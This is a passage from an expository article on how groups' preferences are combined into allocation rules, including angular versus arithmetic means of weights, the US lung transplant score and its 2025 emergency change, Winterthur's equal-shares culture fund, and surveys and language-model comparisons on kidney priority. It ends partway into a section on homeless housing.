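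To see how often two rules agree, take a random pair of pantries and subtract one's features from the other's. The result is another arrow, and a rule prefers the first pantry if this arrow lies within 90 degrees of its own. Two rules separated by an angle θ disagree only when the difference arrow falls into one of two wedges, each θ degrees wide. If it is equally likely to point in any direction, this happens with probability 2θ/360, so

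P(agree) = 1 − θ/180

The two groups are 170 degrees apart, so they agree on about 6% of pairs and dispute the other 94%.

The average of their weights is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.98, 0.17), or about (0.21, 0.07), an arrow pointing at 18.6 degrees. The two strong views on size nearly cancel, and the remainder is in the majority's direction. The majority therefore agrees with the averaged rule on 90% of pairs, and the minority on only 16%.

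Even the 16% makes the rule look better than it is, because it includes the pairs on which everyone agrees. The minority gets its preferred outcome in 11% of the disputed pairs. The table shows how this figure falls as the groups' views diverge.

| Angle between the groups | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 170° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed pairs won by a 40% minority | 39% | 37% | 34% | 26% | 11% | 0% |

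Feffer and colleagues found that a minority of any size gets less than its share, and that the shortfall grows the more the minority disagrees with the majority.

The result is worse if people misreport their weights to influence the average. Suppose the groups are 90 degrees apart, with the minority caring only about waiting time. If the majority pretends to want pantries with long waits penalised by reporting an arrow at −42 degrees, the average matches its true view. The minority then loses every dispute and can't do better by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever such a stable outcome exists. For a 40% minority, it exists only if the groups are less than about 138 degrees apart. At wider angles, one side always has a reason to change its report.

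Group members don't need to conspire, but they must know roughly where the average lies and how big the groups are, and be able to set their weights directly. Someone answering random comparisons before seeing anybody else's model would find this much harder, so the result for honest reports is more worrying in practice.

Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using one randomly chosen person's rule also gives nobody a reason to lie, and it gives each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, but it ignores everyone else's rule.

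### The angular mean

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, asked whether any single set of weights could treat all groups proportionally. They require that a group making up a share αᵢ of the voters agree with the rule on at least a share αᵢ of all pairs. They call this individual proportionality, and measure it over a long series of decisions as

Long-run level = the smallest value, over all groups i, of (expected share of pairs on which group i agrees with the rule) / αᵢ

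The rule is proportional if the level is at least 1. In the pantry example, the arithmetic mean gives the minority 16% instead of the 40% it is owed, so the level is 0.4.

Their solution is to average the angles instead of the weights. The angular mean is the direction θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ αᵢ × (angle between θ and θᵢ)²

For the pantries, the sum is 0.6a² + 0.4(170 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.4 × 170 = 68 degrees. The resulting rule is 68 degrees from the majority's rule and 102 degrees from the minority's.

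| | Direction | Weight on size | Weight on waiting | Majority agrees | Minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.6° | 0.95 | 0.32 | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 68° | 0.37 | 0.93 | 62% | 43% |

Of the disputed pairs, the minority now wins exactly 40%.

Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is proportional in the long run for any number of groups and features. The main step is to show that it never lies more than (1 − αᵢ) × 180 degrees from group i. If it did, moving the rule to the other side of that group would give a smaller sum of squared angles, so the original direction could not have been the minimum. Proportionality then follows from the formula for agreement. There is no formula for the angular mean when there are many groups, so a computer has to search for it, usually starting from the arithmetic mean.

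The proof assumes spherical symmetry, meaning that candidates are spread evenly in every direction around the centre of the feature space. Baharav and colleagues suggest that percentile scores on independent features satisfy this, but these scores are spread evenly over a square rather than a disc, so they satisfy it only roughly. Real features are also often correlated. If larger pantries had always waited longer, for example, the rule at 68 degrees would produce the majority's choice in every dispute. In the researchers' tests with less symmetric candidates, however, the angular mean remained proportional.

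The compromise can also look strange to the people it is meant to serve, because waiting time dominates the merged rule even though the majority gave it no weight and the minority gave it very little. If the minority's weight on waiting were −0.17 instead of 0.17, the angular mean would jump from 68 to −68 degrees, and the pantries that had waited longest would drop towards the bottom of the ranking. The arithmetic mean would move only from 18.6 to −18.6 degrees. So when groups are almost directly opposed, a small change in the weight one group gives a minor feature can greatly change the merged rule. Participants should see the merged weights before anyone adopts them.

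Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile people whose values conflict, and want participants to have ways to debate their differences as well.

### Proportional over time, but not every time

A group that gets its share in the long run can still lose every comparison on a particular day. Suppose the two groups are now equal in size and four pantries are available, numbered in order along a line on which each larger pantry has also waited longer. Any fixed set of weights gives scores that rise or fall steadily along this line, so the rule ranks the pantries either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 4, 3, 2, 1. Either ranking agrees with one group on all six pairs and with the other on none. The ranking 1, 4, 3, 2 would agree with each group on three pairs, but no fixed weights can produce it.

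Baharav and colleagues use nearly lined-up candidates like these to prove a limit on fixed linear rules. They average the level of the worst-treated group in each batch of candidates over batches. For every batch size from three upwards, there are electorates for which no fixed linear rule can bring this average up to 1. The gap between the single-batch and long-run levels shrinks quickly as batches grow, at worst roughly in proportion to 1/√m for batches of m candidates. The Pittsburgh system ranked hundreds of organisations at a time, so the gap there would be small.

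A more serious limitation for allocation is that the guarantee counts every pair in the ranking equally. A food donation goes to only one organisation, and the dispatcher's screen shows only twelve. A group could get its way on its share of the pairs, but only among organisations at the bottom of the list and never among those with a chance of getting the food. Baharav and colleagues leave decisions other than ranking to future work.

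### Tests on real preferences

The researchers compared five methods on the learned weights of 19 people from the Pittsburgh food study, 404 people who had answered questions about kidneys and 137 who had judged driverless-car dilemmas. The average angle between two people's weights was 62, 57 and 21 degrees respectively. Because people agreed so much, the arithmetic and angular means were never much more than one degree apart, and all five methods performed almost equally well. The person who agreed least with the combined result agreed with it on about 58% of pairs in the food data, 33% in the kidney data and 81% in the driverless-car data.

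All the methods easily passed the proportionality test, but the test is very weak for a large group. With 404 people, it requires a ranking to agree with a single person on only 0.25% of pairs, whereas a random ranking would agree with each person on about half.

Baharav and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only two features from each dataset, choosing the pair that made the angles between people vary most. The table gives the long-run levels for four methods. Proportional Sequential Borda is a newer rule that picks the Borda winner, reduces the voting weight of the people who contributed most to the win, and repeats for each place in the ranking.

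| Two-feature data | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Driverless cars | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The angular mean passes on all three datasets, while the arithmetic mean fails on two. But the ordinary Borda count beats the angular mean on two of the three, and a rule can pass and still agree very little with some people. With the kidney data, a level of 3.3 means that the worst-treated person agrees with the angular mean on less than 1% of pairs.

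The angular mean did better in the final test, which used small samples of people chosen to form widely separated groups. Its level and that of Proportional Sequential Borda rose steadily with the number of people. The levels of the arithmetic mean and the ordinary Borda count stayed close to 1 and often fell below it.

### What a fixed, linear rule gives up

Proportional Sequential Borda does so well because it can adjust within each batch. It guarantees every voter their share of the pairs in each batch, rounded down to a whole number. Other voting rules keep track of earlier decisions, so they can make up for past losses, which fixed weights can't do. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a university department in which 20% of the staff work on one topic. If the department hires one person a year by majority vote, those staff may never get a new colleague in their field, whereas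 a proportional rule would give them at least one hire every five years.

A clinic can also publish them, and a refused applicant can check the sum. Their ranking of two candidates doesn't depend on who else is in the running, whereas under the Borda count it can. In the example with 200 voters, Hilltop beat Eastside. If Riverside, which was not going to get the donation anyway, closes for the day, the same votes give Eastside 110 points and Hilltop 90, so the food goes to Eastside instead.

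Kahng and colleagues describe how the Pittsburgh system explained its recommendations without relying on one set of weights. Besides the groups' rankings, it showed the features on which each organisation stood out. A dispatcher can see from this why an organisation came top, but a pantry would struggle to work out what would have changed the result.

If people largely agree, a fixed rule sacrifices almost nothing and is easier to defend. A designer can check how closely people agree by measuring the angles between their weights before choosing a method. Rounding merged weights to simpler numbers is also fairly safe, since turning a rule by 5 degrees lowers any group's agreement with it by at most about 3 percentage points when candidates are spread evenly in all directions.

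### How many votes each group should have

All these methods require a weight for each voter. The Pittsburgh participants gave the groups unequal shares of the vote, and the researchers divided each group's share evenly among its members. Out of 100 votes, each employee therefore had about 15, each recipient representative 3 and each donor fewer than 2.

| Group | People | Share participants chose | Equal votes per group | Equal votes per person |
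|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 25% | 13% |
| Recipients | 8 | 24% | 25% | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 25% | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 25% | 26% |

Neither equal votes per person nor equal votes per group is neutral. Equal votes per person would have made the result depend on recruitment, and the researchers could have doubled the donors' influence by signing up more of them. When each group has an equal vote, the result depends on how the groups are defined. For example, treating donors and volunteers as one group of supporters would cut their combined share of the vote from a half to a third.

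Nearly all the participants, including donors, gave donors the least say because their involvement ends once the food leaves. They put recipients and volunteers in between, because recipients have to accept the donations and volunteers see both the pickup and the delivery.

Participants favoured staff because staff know the operation. That is a good reason to trust their judgement about travel time, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much poverty should count, which is a question of values. A vote on whole rankings can't separate these questions, but a designer who merges weights could, for instance by giving staff more say over practical factors and recipients more say over need.

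Proportional methods take each group's share of the vote as given, so they don't settle what the shares should be. Baharav and colleagues gave each person an equal vote and found that their results held when they varied the votes at random. With the shares chosen in Pittsburgh, and assuming that the members of each group agreed with one another, a proportional rule would have to match the three employees' choices on nearly half of all comparisons and the eight recipient representatives' choices on about a quarter.

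## Public processes that set a rule, and whether people accept the result

Beyond the food-donation study, people's choices have helped shape at least two rules for allocating something scarce. In the United States, patients and hospital staff helped set the weights in the score that ranks people waiting for a lung. In the Swiss city of Winterthur, residents chosen by lottery designed part of the rule that divides a fund for local culture.

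### A single score for lung patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for offering donor organs across the United States. Its old lung rule sorted patients into 36 classes by features such as age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them only within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the official proposal for a new rule, explains that these class boundaries prevented a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor with a compatible blood type from moving ahead of one 249 miles away with an identical blood type, even if the first patient was much closer to death.

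Since March 2023, each patient has instead had a score out of 100, which is the weighted sum of ratings from 0 to 100 on nine attributes. For example, a rating of 75.608 for urgency, which has a weight of 25%, adds 18.902 points. The lung committee, made up of clinicians, other specialists and community representatives, had to recommend the weights and asked the public to help.

OPTN used a method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compared goals instead of comparing candidates as in Pittsburgh. For each pair of goals, they chose the more important one and rated how much more important it was, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme).

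Suppose a respondent named Grace thinks urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant and four times as much as nearness to the donor, and that survival matters three times as much as nearness. Each row of the table compares one goal with the others. A goal's weight is the geometric mean of its row (the cube root of the product of its three numbers) divided by the sum of all three geometric means.

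| | Urgency | Survival | Nearness | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Nearness | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Grace's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as nearness, urgency should count six times as much as nearness, but she said four. The calculation gives a compromise of about 4.6.

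A common way to merge people's answers is to take the geometric mean of each comparison. If Grace thinks urgency is 4 times as important as nearness and Henry thinks it is 1/4 as important, the geometric mean is 1, so the merged answer treats the two goals as equally important, which neither of them believes.

### How far the committee followed the public

In all, 196 people took part in the exercise. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020), 44% were transplant hospital professionals, 31% were patients and 5% were members of the general public or "other". Most of the rest worked elsewhere in transplantation. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. The patient group also included families and living donors, and only 17% of its 57 members, about ten people, were waiting for an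 organ or related to someone who was.

Participants could influence only the weights, and the committee could still choose different ones. OPTN also commissioned an analysis to estimate the weights implicit in the old rule.

| Goal | Old rule | Public exercise | Adopted in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency and survival after transplant, together | 10% | 40–50% | 50% |
| Priority for under-18s | 4% | about 20% | 20% |
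| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 5% | unclear | 15% |
| Priority for past living donors | none | about 12% | 5% |
| Efficient placement (short distances) | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The biggest change was the fall in the weight on distance, but little of it can be attributed to the public, because committee members gave distance a weight of 9% in the same exercise.

The balance between urgency and survival is better evidence that the public influenced the rule. The old rule counted urgency twice as much as survival, and the committee's own answers counted it three times as much. Most of the public wanted the two to count equally, and the committee asked for simulations of equal weights to see the effect of that preference. In the second round of simulations, waiting-list deaths fell from 435 under the old rule to 260 with equal weights and to 231 with urgency counting double. The committee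 adopted equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant.

Written comments also influenced the rule. Some participants objected that survival in the first year after a transplant was too short a measure. The committee changed it to five years after an analysis showed that five-year survival could be predicted about as reliably as one-year survival.

The committee cut the weight the public gave to past living donors by more than half. Miller and Alcorn explain that such donors very rarely need a lung, and that giving them more weight would mean giving other factors less. The second reason is weak, because if every other weight shrinks in proportion, patients who have never donated an organ stay in the same order, and the extra weight matters only when a past donor is on the list.

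It isn't clear how much weight the public wanted to give hard-to-match biology. Miller and Alcorn put it at about 40% in one passage, but their figures for the other goals leave less than 20% for it. The committee settled on 15%, partly because simulations suggested that too much weight on blood type would leave patients with easier-to-match types worse off than the rest.

The exercise also left out a choice that can matter as much as the weights, which is how to turn a patient's condition into a rating. For urgency, the committee chose a steep curve:

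Urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Here d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. A patient with no days left gets all 25 points. One expected to live half the year gets only about 4, whereas a straight scale would give 12.5, and that difference is larger than the whole bonus for having donated an organ. The committee's reason for the curve was that losing a day takes away a quarter of the remaining chances of a patient who can wait four days, but only a hundredth for one who can wait a hundred. Choosing a curve is also a judgement about fairness, but the participants never compared one curve with another.

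### The emergency change of 2025

Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report that early studies have found higher transplant rates under the new score. The public's 10% weight for distance did not last. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, documented a rise in lungs going to patients out of ranked order, which coincided with the move to the new score.

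OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that the board responded on 20 November 2025 by using an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance to 15% and reduce all the other weights in proportion. The board hoped that shorter travel distances would simplify logistics and lead organ organisations to follow the ranking.

The board also replaced the scale for distance, so scores changed more than the new weight alone would suggest. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points less than one 400 nautical miles away. The gap is now 9 points, as large as the difference in urgency points between a patient expected to die at once and one expected to live about seven more weeks. The 2021 simulations predicted nine more waiting-list deaths with a 15% weight than with a 10% weight, but they used the older scales, which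 penalized distance less.

The public was to comment only after the change took effect. OPTN's *Board of Directors Monthly Meeting* (2026) reports that staff were still implementing the change in February 2026, and OPTN's monitoring plan dates the change from 7 May 2026. The board's resolution requires public comment within six months of the change taking effect, and the change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. Counting from 7 May, the deadline for comment fell in early November 2026, and the change would lapse in May 2027.

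In a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups objected that the lung committee's unanimous recommendations "appear to have been overridden" and argued that the problem had largely resolved itself. OPTN describes the change as one of several options the committee had reviewed, but doesn't say which one the committee preferred. The 2020 exercise therefore shaped the score for about three years but gave the public no power to keep the weights in place.

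### Kidneys: a larger exercise without a rule

OPTN planned to move kidneys to the same kind of score. Between January and March 2022, 431 people compared eight attributes in pairs, 28 pairs in all. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 65% were transplant hospital professionals and only 10% were patients. Because hospital staff dominated the overall result, OPTN also published a version that weighted six groups equally.

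Averaged across the groups, participants ranked patients who could no longer have dialysis highest and patients who lived near the donor lowest. These rankings may depend partly on the wording. Four days into the exercise, OPTN changed its description of "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the kidney would otherwise need a very long flight, so early and late participants answered slightly different questions.

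In January 2025, OPTN (2025) reported that the kidney committee had identified ten attributes but was still working on their weights. By July, OPTN (2025) listed the project as paused. More than three years after the exercise, its results had not been used to allocate any kidneys.

### Dividing a culture fund in Winterthur

Participants had more control in Winterthur, where a foundation lets a committee of residents give out about 400,000 Swiss francs a year. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers drew 250 residents by lot; 42 agreed to join and 38 stayed to the end. Each received 500 francs for several months of meetings and online work. About 62% had a university-level education, and the median age was 52. Yang helped to design the process and Scheurer works for the foundation, so they were evaluating their own project.

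The year before, committee members had allocated half the money by individual online votes and half through group discussion, funding 35 projects in all. Several members were unsure whether to back the projects they liked or the ones they judged good for the city. Popular projects got little scrutiny because the votes had funded them before the discussion began.

For 2025, the organisers combined votes and group judgements in one calculation based on the method of equal shares. Public budgeting programmes usually rank projects by votes and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Suppose ten residents have 10,000 francs to spend. Six support a concert, a street festival and a film series, and the other four support a puppet theatre and a choir workshop.

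| Project | Cost in francs | Supporters | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2,400 | 6 | 400 |
| Puppet theatre | 1,800 | 4 | 450 |
| Choir workshop | 2,200 | 4 | 550 |
| Street festival | 3,600 | 6 | 600 |
| Film series | 4,000 | 6 | 667 |

If votes alone decide, the three projects with six supporters use up the whole 10,000 francs and the other four residents get nothing. Under equal shares, each resident starts with 1,000 francs of pretend money, which can only go to projects they support. The method funds the project with the lowest cost per supporter first, so the six pay 400 each for the concert. The four then pay 450 each for the puppet theatre and their remaining 550 each for the choir workshop. The six spend their last 600 each on the festival, which leaves no money for the film series. The six have then decided how 60% of the money is spent, and the four have decided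 the other 40%.

People can also support projects to different degrees. Write u for the points a person gives a project, b for the money they have left and c for the project's cost. The method looks for the lowest price per point, q, at which the supporters can cover the cost:

c = Σ min(q × u, b)

Each supporter pays in proportion to their points until their money runs out, and the others then pay more to make up the difference.

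### What the residents designed, and what it changed

The committee first agreed on eight aims for culture funding, such as arousing curiosity, connecting people or helping newcomers to the cultural scene. Each member then spread 15 points across these aims to set their weights. Curiosity and learning received the most weight (19%), and tradition and history the least (6%). Members also chose how much of the budget should depend on individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80% but averaged almost exactly 50%, so the committee split the budget equally between individual votes and the eight aims.

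The process then treated each aim as an extra voter with its own money. Individuals had a little over 5,000 francs each, while the curiosity aim had about 36,000. On the decision day, small groups discussed the projects under each aim and awarded points on that aim's behalf. In the afternoon, each person gave out 20 points of their own. A travelling puppet theatre got the 14,893 francs it had asked for from the individuals and groups together, although neither could have funded it alone.

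The members did not choose the method of equal shares itself, and the organisers altered it. The published procedure funds the affordable project with the most spending power behind it, instead of the one with the lowest price. No voter can overspend, so a majority still can't take everything, but the original method's mathematical guarantees do not necessarily hold. Yang and Scheurer accept that it is debatable whether their version is still proportional, mainly because the aims have unequal budgets.

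They compared the result with what would have happened if the committee had simply funded the projects with the most points.

| | Projects funded | Average grant in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Most individual points first | 35 | 10,855 |
| Most group points first | 33 | 11,476 |
| Komitee Equal Shares | 43 | 8,812 |

The new rule spread the money over a larger number of smaller projects. Yang and Scheurer also scored each set of projects by how well it served the eight aims, and the new rule's set scored 86.0, compared with 71.0 and 68.5 for the alternatives. All three sets score about 2 points per project, so the new rule's total is higher because it funded more projects rather than better ones.

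The new rule also differed from the alternatives in both how it selected projects and which points it counted, because it used both kinds of points and each alternative used only one. Ranking projects by their combined points would have separated the effect of equal shares from the effect of mixing the votes. People might also have voted differently under another rule. Of the 32 people who answered a survey, ten said that the algorithm had affected their decisions, and one reported ignoring projects with no chance of winning.

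Individual votes were less independent than the equal split suggests, since people saw the groups' points before casting their own. They were much more likely to give points to projects with broad support from other groups. But they seem to have been less willing to do so when a project had already done better in the groups than its earlier online ratings suggested. A project's cost made no measurable difference to their votes, so any limit on expensive projects had to come from the rule.

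A receipt for every voter and every aim showed which projects their money had paid for. Some members still found the calculation hard to follow, partly because the organisers presented it in a hurry at the end of a long day. One wrote, "I didn't fully understand the algorithm behind it," but added that a lot of thought seemed to have gone into it.

### Being heard and having power

Another member had been "clearly in the minority" and was satisfied anyway. Political scientists call this losers' consent, which means that people accept a decision as legitimate even though they wanted a different one. Organisers often hope that giving people a say will produce it.

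The Winterthur project offers only weak support for that hope. Thirty of the 32 committee members surveyed were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part, but this doesn't show whether they accepted the outcome. Like the food-donation study, the project had no comparison group of people without a say. The members also had little of their own at stake. The decisions affected the applicants, and 78 of the 121 proposals got no money. The survey didn't include applicants, so it can't show whether those who were rejected found the decisions fairer because 38 residents made them.

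Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested losers' consent in a randomised experiment with 181 online workers. They separately varied whether a person gave an AI system a 45-minute spoken interview about their life and their views on issues such as the minimum wage, and whether the person explored a display of other people's views. The display mapped interviewees by a language model's prediction of how strongly they would support a proposal, such as a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour. Users listened to recordings of three people with different positions, and then saw the decision.

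Everyone encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted them more and understood other people's views better. They weren't consistently more willing to engage with those people, and seeing the range of opinion sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

The display made losing easier to accept just by showing people why others disagreed with them, without giving anyone more power over the decision. This may not hold for someone who is denied a donor lung, since the workers lost only a vote on a policy that nobody was going to carry out.

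*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) more directly separated the effect of being heard from the effect of having influence. In the experiment, 179 people received a goal for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenters set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. People who spoke afterwards rated the procedure as fairer than people who never spoke, and those who spoke beforehand rated it fairer still.

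A high fairness rating is therefore poor evidence that participants had any influence. Comparing what they asked for with the final rule gives better evidence. By that comparison, the lung committee's move to equal weights for urgency and survival suggests participants had influence, even though the exercise was only advisory and nobody measured how they felt about it. People comment on the emergency change after the decision, as in the weaker version of the 1990 experiment, but the board can still act on their comments by letting the change lapse.

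Neither experiment compared binding with advisory input among people who then lost something they needed, so an organisation may still be able to gain some acceptance by holding a hearing that changes nothing. Participants can protect themselves a little by insisting on a published list of what they asked for, what the organisation did instead and why, much as OPTN provided for the lung weights in 2021.

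## The priorities and fairness tests people choose

Someone who already knows their score will usually favour the rule that helps them, as Ana and Elif would at the clinic. To prevent this, the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. Rawls argued that they would want the worst-off to be as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average income, because each of them would be equally likely to end up in any position. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had people make this choice in a laboratory, with money at stake.

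### Choosing incomes behind the veil

Each group of five chose among four rules for distributing income. An invented example, in thousands of dollars a year, shows how the rules differ.

| Distribution | The five incomes | Average | Lowest | Gap | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 25, 30, 40, 60 | 33 | 10 | 50 | Highest average |
| B | 15, 22, 28, 36, 49 | 30 | 15 | 34 | Highest average with a guaranteed minimum (here 14) |
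| C | 18, 20, 22, 25, 30 | 23 | 18 | 12 | Highest minimum (Rawls's rule) |
| D | 13, 21, 27, 32, 37 | 26 | 13 | 24 | Highest average with a limit on the gap (here 25) |

Participants studied the rules individually and then discussed them until all five agreed on one. A group that wanted a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap also had to set the amount. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a place in an income distribution that fitted the group's rule and paid them accordingly.

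In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that nearly four fifths of the groups in their experiment chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Most of the rest chose the highest average alone, and almost none chose Rawls's rule. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents chose the guaranteed-minimum rule even more often than people had, although their choices varied with the language model and the language their personal descriptions were written in.

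Defenders of Rawls can reasonably reply that the participants were playing for a few dollars, while Rawls was thinking of a whole life that might turn out to be unbearable. A guaranteed minimum is also the obvious compromise between the highest average and the highest minimum, and a group that needs unanimity has reason to compromise.

Rawls had considered mixed rules of this kind, and objected that people can't decide how high the minimum should be without some further principle. In the table, a minimum of 10 selects A, which also has the highest average. A minimum of 14 selects B, and a minimum of 16 selects C, which is Rawls's own choice. Two groups could therefore agree on a mixed rule and still disagree about what the poorest person should get.

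Deck and colleagues also make the more general point that a consensus about fairness doesn't prove that the popular answer is right. A designer can still learn from it which rules people are likely to accept.

### Who should get the kidney

Money can be divided so that everyone gets a minimum, but a kidney can go to only one patient, so some patients must come before others. Suppose that in a kidney exchange Maria can swap donors with either Sam or Theo, but not both. Two people get a transplant either way, so the software has to choose between Sam and Theo.

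In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked 100 people online to name four patient attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers favoured considering age and 10 opposed it. For health habits, such as diet and drug use, the figures were 53 and 5, and for other aspects of health they were 44 and 9. Only 18 answers favoured considering dependents, and most people didn't find it acceptable to consider race.

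These counts partly reflect which factors came to mind. The instructions gave age as an example, and people thinking about medicine may not have thought of criminal records, whatever they would have said if asked about them directly.

The researchers kept the three most popular attributes and gave each two values, which made eight fictional patients. A different group of 289 people compared all 28 pairs. The heavy drinkers had five drinks a day before their diagnosis, and the light drinkers had one a month. The scores come from the pooled model that Freedman later revised.

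| Patient | How often people chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
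| 70, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Respondents strongly favoured younger patients, but not in every case. They usually chose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer. They also counted heavy drinking against a patient more than skin cancer. They may have held drinkers responsible for their illness, or they may have expected a drinker's new kidney to fail sooner. A policy-maker would need to know which reason people had in mind, but the comparisons can't show this. If people expected the kidney to fail sooner, doctors could check whether that is true.

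Freedman and colleagues next added the scores to a simulated exchange, using them only to choose between sets of swaps that gave the same number of transplants. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient did about equally well without the scores, but when they were used, the most popular type found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of this change was among patients who were hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB. Other patients usually had enough possible swaps to get a kidney anyway.

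The exact scores hardly affected the matches. The researchers replaced them with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and got almost the same matches. This is to be expected, because a tie-break picks the higher score however small the lead. The sizes of the weights matter much more in a rule like the lung score, which adds up many attributes.

Freedman and colleagues warn against using their scores in a real exchange. Their study reduced age to two values, and people judging a patient with skin cancer in remission should be able to ask an expert about the prognosis. The respondents were online workers, who may not represent the public, and the researchers say patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should take part. They add that medical training doesn't obviously help anyone decide how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

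### Flipping a coin instead

The 289 respondents had to pick a patient every time. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let some people ask for a coin flip instead. Their pilot study asked 15 questions about fictional patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. The 62 people who could ask for a coin flip did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%, while 60 others had to choose a patient.

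Many people who chose to flip a coin apparently leaned toward one patient but preferred not to act on it. Among people who had to choose a patient, 83% of answers went to the more popular one. Among people who could flip a coin instead, the figure was 89%, excluding the flips. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that were coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient had those people been forced to choose.

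The clearest example of how forced choices can mislead concerns responsibility for illness. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When a coin flip was an option, most people preferred it. A designer who saw only the forced choices might conclude that the public wants to penalise patients for one extra drink a week.

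In a larger study, each participant made 40 comparisons, and 106 of the 132 who could flip a coin did so at least once. McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations against each person's answers and found that no single one worked for everybody. For 29 people, the best explanation was that they flipped when the patients seemed about equally deserving. For another 22, it was that they flipped when both patients seemed very deserving, and for 11, when one seemed much more deserving than the other.

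People generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents, but they differed in how much weight they gave each factor. In the separate kidney data that Baharav and colleagues used, two people would agree on about 68% of pairs of patients on average if patients were spread evenly.

### Asking a language model

A hospital might ask a language model instead of surveying people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers from earlier kidney studies, including the two above, with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded.

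On 14 questions about age, drinking and dependents, 17% of human answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6%. Like people, the models generally favored younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they did not always favor patients with more dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favored those with fewer.

People and models differed more when attributes conflicted. Among the eight patients in the table above, people usually put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts. In cases that an earlier study had designed to divide opinion, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to time spent waiting and to obesity.

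The models also rarely chose to flip a coin. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference to a few models, but they still chose it far less often than people did. Training smaller models on 3,960 human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them flip coins more often, but more than 60% of those flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

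Dickerson and colleagues argue that the spread of a single model's answers matters because a hospital would use one model repeatedly, so patients would face that spread. This is their reply to the objection that one model answering many times shouldn't be expected to vary as much as a crowd. The reply is convincing if the model stands in for the public, because a survey that reports near-unanimity when a sixth of answers differ from the majority would mislead the people designing the rule.

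### The neediest household or the best result

Neither Freedman and colleagues nor McElfresh and colleagues gave people a forecast of what a transplant would achieve. Forecasts can change the priorities people express. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues asked online workers which of two homeless households should get transitional housing with long-term support and which should go to an emergency shelter.

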